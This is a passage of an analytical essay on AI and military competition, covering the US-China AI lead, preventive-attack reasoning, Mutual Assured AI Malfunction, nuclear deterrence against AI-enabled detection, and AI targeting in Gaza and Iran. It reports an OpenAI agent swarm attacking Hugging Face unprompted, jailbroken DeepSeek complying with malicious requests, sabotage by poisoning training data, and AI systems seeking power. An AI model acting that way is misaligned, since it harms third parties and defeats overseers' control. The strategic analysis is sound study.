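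In practice Washington is less consistent. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and that his administration has held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. One reason is that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths. American manufacturers need these for drones and precision-guided missiles, so a plan to outproduce China in drones would depend partly on Chinese minerals.

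According to Anthropic, strategists in China's People's Liberation Army have a similar aim. They hope to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it through "intelligentization", the spread of AI through their forces. Anthropic also says the army is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic has a stake in this account, since it competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter export controls. China's government publicly calls for cooperation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold others back.

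### Months of lead and years of production

The American lead is short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or copying proven methods. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

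The table converts these leads into years of research at the old pace, assuming AI makes military research ten times faster. Aschenbrenner's "century in a decade" implies roughly that speed-up, but nobody has observed one that large.

| Lead | Months | Equivalent years of research |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's estimate of the present lead | 6–7 | 5–6 |
| Amodei's upper range for the present lead | 6–12 | 5–10 |
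| ChinaTalk's estimate if Chinese developers could not follow | 13–14 | 11–12 |
| Anthropic's goal | 12–24 | 10–20 |
| Aschenbrenner's "healthy" lead | 24 | 20 |
| Amodei's Marines and swordsmen | 36 | 30 |

A lead would have to be about two years long to match the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the US-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a few months could be decisive if AI systems improve their successors fast enough. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of progress at the earlier pace, research would have to run about 34 times faster.

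Research is also not the same as equipment. The coalition in 1991 had its advantage in weapons that its troops already owned and knew how to use. How long a new advantage lasts in the field depends on how quickly each side can build:

time ahead in the field = lead in AI + rival's production time − leader's production time

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in AI and both sides need three years to turn a new design into trained, equipped forces. The leader's forces are ready in month 36 and the rival's in month 43, so the leader has the military advantage for seven months. If the rival can build its forces in 30 months, that advantage lasts only one month. The rival also reaches the leader's starting level of AI in month seven, more than two years before the leader's forces are ready, and can use that time to prepare. The leader would need a lead of more than three years to complete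 its forces before the rival's AI catches up.

Faster factories solve this only if the leader alone has them. If both sides cut production to 18 months, the leader is still ahead for seven months, although the rival has less warning. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China may build faster. He notes that in the past decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

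Software may be faster to field than hardware. Anthropic argues that a government could put a new model's abilities in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination into the field "in weeks, not years". If that takes one month, a seven-month lead gives the holder six months of use before its rival has an equivalent model. But better swarm coordination is useful only to forces that already have drones. Stefan Bauschard makes the same point against Amodei in *The Race to What?* (2026), arguing that somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the units. Britain's plan for its digital targeting web runs to 2029/30 even though much of the work is connecting equipment.

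Armed forces also have to learn to use what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation. He compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Large equipment may even be out of date when it arrives. For example, the last Columbia-class submarine might be if AI sped up undersea sensing tenfold.

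Aschenbrenner answers that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an opponent's military by hacking, or direct a small drone swarm against its leaders, without waiting for an industrial build-up. His argument that a lead of months could be enough depends heavily on such attacks, because without them the lead would have to last for years.

The American advantage in computing may last longer than the American lead in models. In January 2026, Amodei judged China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the computing advantage at about nine to one and argues that it increasingly becomes an advantage in research and labour as AI improves. That ratio is large between great powers, but far less than a hundredfold.

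### The charge of recklessness

Critics think the race for such a lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard observes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes it will obey whichever government gets it first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it also induces others to race.

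Supporters of a lead reply that if the democracies held back, a less careful rival would take the lead instead. Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results show weaker protection against misuse, but they are little evidence of who would keep better control of a superintelligence. American developers have also had serious failures of control. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

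A lead can also give developers time to pause. Aschenbrenner expects that they may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could pause that long and keep three-quarters of its lead. A country two months ahead would fall behind if it paused, and he thinks it would almost certainly keep racing. If the lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it.

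The Hugging Face attack helped to convince Amodei that companies should start using this time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress and wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", and unless China slowed too, he would let them slow down only by the length of that lead. By his own figures the lead is at most about a year, so the democracies could not safely gain two years by themselves.

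The calculation may be less strict than it looks, because Chinese developers gain speed by following American ones. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for an extra six months. If following saves Chinese developers about six months, they would lose roughly as much time as the Americans gave up, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it. The argument is weaker if China obtains American methods through spies, since delaying a release doesn't prevent theft.

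In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that export controls should stay while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. Trump has rejected calls for the government to slow AI development, so any delay is voluntary for now. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a ninth to a quarter of the lead Amodei describes, but its American competitors are not required to wait.

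## The case that one side's lead invites attack

A country that expects to be at a rival's mercy has a reason to attack before the rival's lead is complete. Aschenbrenner accepts this risk, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it defeats plans like his. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound, which satellites could easily observe and missiles could destroy. They argue that China wouldn't just wait for the result, because it would face either American domination or an AI that nobody controlled.

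The danger remains even if the leader wants only to defend itself. Between nuclear powers, a defensive lead can be especially alarming.

### Why a shield can encourage a first strike

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads, and the leader could destroy 250 of them in a surprise attack. The leader is also building interceptors that each stop one warhead.

| Interceptors | Warheads that get through if the rival attacks first | Warheads that get through if the leader attacks first |
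|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50 |
| 25 | 275 | 25 |
| 50 | 250 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 interceptors, the shield barely helps against a full attack, but it stops everything the rival could send after losing most of its warheads. A shield of this size therefore protects the leader only if the leader strikes first. The leader may not plan to do so, but the rival has to allow for the possibility, and in a crisis it would be under pressure to launch while it still had all 300 warheads. Real interceptors miss, so the leader could never count on the zero in the table, but the rival can't rely on those misses to let its warheads through.

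With 300 interceptors, the leader is safe whoever attacks first. Drexler wants both sides to have this overwhelming defence, and if they reach it together, neither can threaten the other. A country that builds alone has to pass through the dangerous middle stage, after which its rival has no deterrent.

The United States and the Soviet Union recognised the problem and restricted missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues list a very good missile defence among possible AI-enabled "superweapons", because it would remove an opponent's ability to strike back.

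AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without a shield. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly justifying a nuclear response. Such weapons might also destroy command posts, or the nuclear weapons themselves, before anyone could react. Better intelligence might reveal where submarines and mobile launchers are, and AI advice might leave commanders less time to think. The mere impression that an opponent can do these things could lead a state to put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

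The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence designed them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a groundless fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

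### The preventive-attack condition

The same fear could lead to an attack in peacetime, years before the leader is ready. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It may be restrained or aggressive, and the weaker state doesn't know which. Write c for what an attack now would cost the weaker state, L for what it would lose if the leader later used the advantage against it, and p for the chance of that happening. If an attack is certain to stop the leader, the weaker state does better by striking when

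c < p × L

Suppose the weaker state would lose 20 by attacking and risks losing 100 by holding back. It does better to attack if the chance of the larger loss is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, the expected loss from holding back is 30, whereas at 10 per cent it is only 10.

An adversary of the United States may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the Americans are on track to get one, or that they would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Each of these doubts lowers p and makes an attack less likely. If the adversary gives the three claims probabilities of 80, 75 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, p is their product, 30 per cent.

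The condition assumes that the weaker state can only attack now, which may be wrong. Suppose the weaker state will learn in a year whether the leader is going to gain the advantage and use it against the weaker state. If it can still attack then with a loss of 20, waiting means losing 20 in the 30 per cent of cases where it has to attack and nothing in the others. That is an average loss of 6, compared with 20 for attacking now. But if the leader's defences will have made an attack impossible by then, waiting means an average loss of 30, and attacking now is the better choice. A government that would have preferred to wait may therefore attack because the leader's defences are nearly finished.

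An attack can also fail. If it has an even chance of stopping the leader, it removes only half of the expected loss, so p has to be above 40 per cent to justify the attack.

Governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

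Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war over AI might not happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed opponent over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were improving themselves at explosive speed. The danger may therefore be low for years and then rise abruptly.

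### Limits that a rival can check

A leader can make an attack less likely by lowering p. Promises do little, because an aggressive government would make them too. Spending money to prove good faith has the same weakness. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, so it would spend the money too. A penalty for breaking the promise would help only if it outweighed everything the leader could gain from domination. American voters might not impose one, since they may not mind their president breaking his word to an adversary. A government also cannot bind its successors, and even the officials who made the promise may change their minds once they have so much power.

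Limits that a rival can check are more convincing, because an aggressive government has a reason to refuse them. Suppose, as above, that the weaker state thinks the leader is as likely to be aggressive as restrained. Suppose also that a restrained leader would always accept the limits, and an aggressive one would accept them one time in five. If the leader accepts, the chance that it is aggressive drops from a half to a sixth, and p falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. A promise that both kinds of leader would make leaves p at 30 per cent.

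In the missile example, a verified cap of 20 interceptors would leave the rival with 30 warheads that could get through even after a surprise attack. For AI, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments.

Another idea, which Drexler published in 1987, is "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To be reassured, the rival would have to be sure that the restrictions were real, that they covered most of the arsenal, and that the leading side wasn't secretly building unrestricted replacements. The weapons would also have to detect an attack reliably, even if either side tried to fool them. A restriction on location would be simpler. For example, a missile that disables itself on entering the rival's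 airspace would only have to determine its own position.

Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Even modest steps can backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way. But the limits need only keep p below the dividing line until the rival catches up or the two sides negotiate something better.

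### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors trust reassurance much less. They rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the expectation of sabotage discourages any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence.

The trigger for an attack is a rival's belief that an AI project poses an unacceptable risk. If the project succeeds, its owner may dominate everyone else. If it fails, an uncontrolled AI may endanger everyone, so even an ally might have a reason to intervene. The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

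One might expect the fear of losing control to stop the racers without any sabotage. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why it may not. In a simplified version of the argument, deploying first brings a prize V if the AI works, while failure, with probability q, brings a disaster D on everyone. The racer that deploys first can expect (1 − q)V − qD. If it lets the other side deploy instead, it gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so it can expect −qD. The gain from going first is

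(1 − q)V

D, the severity of the disaster, has dropped out of the calculation, so a worse disaster gives neither side a reason to stop. This result depends on each side expecting the other to go ahead and on second place being worth nothing. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is great enough. In Tan's model, neither side can attack the other. If sabotage were an option, D would matter again, because sabotage might prevent the disaster.

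The sabotage would start with espionage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is all a state needs to spy on most AI companies. Insiders or hackers could then covertly tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Because training runs are unpredictable anyway, the developer may never realise what happened. If this isn't enough, the attackers can openly use cyberattacks to delete code or disable cooling systems and nearby power stations. The next step is physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a last resort and probably unnecessary. Finally, a desperate state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

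"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default because states have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and corrupt insiders could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. MAIM can work without a treaty, but states need to understand the situation they are in.

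Hendrycks and his co-authors nevertheless recommend several precautions. States should explain in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit missile defences.

MAIM works by making c small in the preventive-attack condition. If c is 2 for covert sabotage, compared with 20 for a missile strike, the same state would act on a 2 per cent chance of disaster. This makes the threat more believable, but it also means a faint suspicion could be enough to set off an attack.

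### Red lines and visibility

Several critics object that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear red line, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

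The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if a power grid went down, while AI research could be automated gradually, with no obvious moment when people stop being involved. Rendall and colleagues suggest that heavy use of AI coding agents is arguably already an early stage of this process. A government could cross the line without noticing, or its rival could decide too soon that it had.

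The speed of progress makes this harder. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections allow months or years, and that better inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce it. They may be right about the cause, but the remedy depends on rivals opening their data centres to each other. Until they do, rivals will know as little about each other's progress under MAIM as in the race it is meant to restrain. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright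 war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that isn't deterred. Such a state would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a good argument that MAIM could delay a bid for dominance, but a weaker argument that it would prevent one.

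### Dispersed computing and escalation

MAIM works best while the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are easy to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to change as chips and algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Deterrence could then slow progress for a while but not halt it. Hendrycks and Khoja claim little more than this, since they want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with stronger verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the extra time could be valuable for safety research, but they also see a risk that states would use it to train AI systems to prevail over rival states, which could encourage the systems to seek power for themselves.

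Milder forms of sabotage, such as hacking, may become impossible before missile strikes do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect state-backed projects to have much better security than today's companies, with large numbers of AI systems fixing software flaws. Drexler expects provably secure software to be among the first benefits of advanced AI, so the milder options could disappear early. If hackers and insiders could no longer do serious damage, missiles would be the only threat left. An attacker might then destroy the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the real project, and the mistake could lead to nuclear war.

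Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to protect their AI projects less heavily, but their strategy also calls for strong security to keep advanced models away from terrorists. Some measures, such as guarding the model while leaving the building exposed, would stop a thief but not a missile. But software that keeps out criminals would also keep out many foreign saboteurs.

An attacker might also target the chip supply. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they prefer international cooperation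 to both.

Another proposal would use deterrence to protect AI projects from attack. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. These threats would make a preventive strike riskier, but they would also protect the kind of project that MAIM is meant to stop.

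## The case that opponents will hide, deceive and adapt

Many scholars of war doubt that a lead in AI would leave every rival helpless. They accept that advanced AI would give its owner better intelligence and faster plans, but they expect opponents to hide their weapons, plant false information and change their methods until much of the advantage is gone. Their doubt matters because much of the fear behind a preventive attack comes from the belief that rivals would be helpless.

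Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason that has little to do with technology, which is that armies try to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two mountain passes by tossing a coin, even the best planner will guard the right one only half the time. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but French and British generals could have encircled the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the best gamble available, but the outcome would still have been uncertain.

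But a defender with enough troops can guard both passes, and Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. His doubts apply much more to controlling a rival than to holding one off.

### False data and limits on computing

After the Gulf War of 1991, many American officers thought they would soon be able to see everything on a battlefield. General Ronald Fogleman, who then led the US Air Force, predicted in 1996 that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that such hopes keep failing for reasons that faster computers can't remove. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains two of these reasons.

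One problem is that information may be wrong. Sensors fail, analysts make mistakes and enemies plant false stories. When reports conflict, an analyst needs some idea of which ones to ignore, and can't get it from the reports alone. If a satellite image shows a missile launcher in a forest and an intercepted phone call places it in a town, intercepting a hundred more calls won't help if the enemy's deception unit made them all.

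The other is the amount of computing required. Suppose satellites take three pictures of ten identical trucks, and a computer has to match the trucks across the pictures. There are about 13 trillion possible ways to do it. An eleventh truck multiplies that number by 121, so even a computer a hundred times as powerful couldn't check them all in the same time. Real programs avoid most of this work, for example by ruling out journeys that no truck could make. But combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

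Lin points out that this difficulty applies to the hardest cases, and ordinary battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also need far less computing, and it is often good enough for a defender deciding where to send its interceptors. It is much less useful to an attacker who has to destroy every nuclear weapon an opponent owns, and the opponent can deliberately make the search as hard as possible.

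### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move from place to place. In an interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI could find them. The task suits AI in many ways. American satellites and intercepts probably already produce more data than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software.

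Faster analysis also shrinks the area an attacker has to search or bombard. A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 7,850 square kilometres an hour after its last sighting. If the attacker can act on the sighting in six minutes, the area is only about 79 square kilometres. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention faster driving among several simple countermeasures, along with decoys and nets over roads. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. The hiding side doesn't need AI as good as its opponent's for any of this.

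Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers. The detector recognises 95 per cent of launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 99 per cent of other vehicles (its specificity). It raises 95 true alarms and misses five launchers. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 other vehicles, which adds 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

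A searcher with plenty of resources can look again. The table shows the average results if all looks are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| Two looks, and both must agree | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Two looks, and either is enough | 99.75 | 0.25 | 1,988 |
| Five looks, and at least three must agree | 99.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

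Five independent looks almost solve the problem of finding hidden launchers, so a large advantage in sensors can be very valuable. But the looks may share a weakness. If ten launchers sit under nets that defeat every sensor, fifty looks will miss all ten, just as five would. If the hider builds 500 decoys that resemble launchers to every sensor, all 500 will raise alarms. In such cases, a different kind of evidence, such as a spy's report, may help more than another thousand cameras.

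Singer and Graham (2025) write in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's army already trains to cause such shared errors. Its soldiers learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed poisoned data to an opponent's AI and to flood the opponent's computers with noise. An article in War on the Rocks describes how an army could also add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that its enemy has no reliable examples of real messages to learn from.

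Hiding has its own dangers. Winter-Levy points out that fast-moving launchers are more likely to have accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces might also let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire.

### Submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers have to rely mainly on sound, which the water distorts. Shipping is also making the oceans noisier, while submarines are getting quieter. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard for other submarines to detect. An essay in Lawfare responding to Aschenbrenner similarly argues that submarines are hard to find because they are small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean.

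AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from sonar, from instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that picks up faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps, but covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and most can't stay out for long. An opponent could also sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

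Temporary success has a historical precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the US Navy never came close to finding every Soviet submarine at once, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

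### The case that finding is winning

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear forces. Countries have traditionally relied on hardening, such as putting missiles in concrete silos, and on concealment. According to the abstract of a talk with the same title, more accurate weapons have weakened hardening, and better remote sensing has weakened concealment. Lieber and Press conclude that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. They want the United States to improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and to avoid reducing its own arsenal.

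In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, also warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines. She considers a wider range of responses by states, which could strengthen their deterrents, build defences or negotiate limits that keep retaliation possible. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s.

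Both sides expect detection to improve but disagree about whether hiding can keep up. Geist thinks AI will be most useful to the hider, because the hider knows its own weapons and can test countermeasures on them, while the searcher has to guess what it will face. Air forces responded to radar by flying bombers lower, jamming the signals and dropping reflective strips called chaff. When missile defences appeared, attackers put several warheads on each missile and added decoys.

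Those countermeasures took time, which a rival may not have. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a dangerous window could open if AI improved faster than states could adapt. A network of ocean sensors would be visible, giving rivals some warning. But if a country suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected, its opponents might not know they needed to respond. The evidence against a lasting ability to find everything is therefore stronger than the evidence against a brief one.

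### From finding weapons to controlling a rival

Finding the weapons is only half of a disarming strike. Suppose that an attacker knows where all 100 launchers are and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys them all only 37 per cent of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Greater resources can improve these odds a great deal. If the attacker fires two missiles at each launcher, and their chances of success are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises to 99 per cent. But if a launcher has moved or is a decoy, both missiles will fail. The attacker also can't test the plan beforehand, and it has to destroy the submarines at about the same time as the launchers.

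It could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, but thinks it might only delay a response. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders appeared to be dead.

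Strategists disagree about whether a strike has to destroy every enemy weapon to be useful. Many academics say destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would make little difference, since the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If a leader accepts the second view, AI doesn't have to find every weapon to make a threat more believable.

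Military superiority may not bring political control. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can rarely make it do what it doesn't want to. The United States also had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These examples suggest that a hundredfold advantage is a poor predictor of political control. They are weaker evidence about how well such an advantage works for defence, because North Korea hasn't conquered South Korea.

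### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, divides war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. It recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience.

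To compare quantity with quality, the report uses a formula from the First World War, the Lanchester square law. A force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 advanced jets against 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone:

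jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. The report takes the nine-to-one ratio from the Messerschmitt 262, the first operational jet fighter, and the American propeller-driven Mustang, and suggests this may be about the largest quality advantage possible over a capable peer. It also estimates that a robotic fighter would cost less than a quarter as much as a crewed Chinese J-20. At that price, 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 J-20s, so the larger force could also be cheaper.

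RAND expects "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. They would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite is overhead. RAND also expects commanders to keep setting goals and letting local units decide how to reach them, because headquarters and front-line units will each still know things the other doesn't. Like Buterin, it thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers in cyberspace, but an attacker who took over a defender's AI security system could gain access to the whole network.

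RAND's analysis assumes that neither side has overwhelming resources, so it doesn't show how a very large advantage would affect these contests. Under the Lanchester formula, a hundredfold advantage in numbers would make up for weapons that were each almost 10,000 times less effective. But the formula assumes that the two forces can find and reach each other, which a hidden opponent tries to prevent.

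The same uncertainty applies to decoys. Suppose an opponent has 100 missiles and 900 decoys that look just like them. A peer with 300 weapons, choosing targets at random, would hit about 30 of the missiles. A far richer attacker could hit all 1,000 objects without knowing which were real. The opponent might respond by adding 9,000 more decoys or hiding some of its missiles. Enough resources would let the attacker hit the extra decoys too, but wouldn't help against missiles it didn't know existed.

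### AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Recent wars provide some evidence of how AI performs against real opponents. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says that armed forces have used AI in operations in places including Gaza, Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) says that AI warfare in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran has had barely any oversight or accountability.

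The most serious claims about Gaza remain allegations. In 2024 the magazine +972 cited Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If both figures are right, as many as 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence.

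The use of AI in the Iran war is better documented. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude model helps rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has confirmed that AI helped his staff process information quickly, but insists that humans decide what to attack.

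Maven reportedly generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the war, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. Foreign Policy puts the total for the war at over 13,000. These figures measure pace, and fast targeting can still include many errors. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of his targets because the rest are camouflaged.

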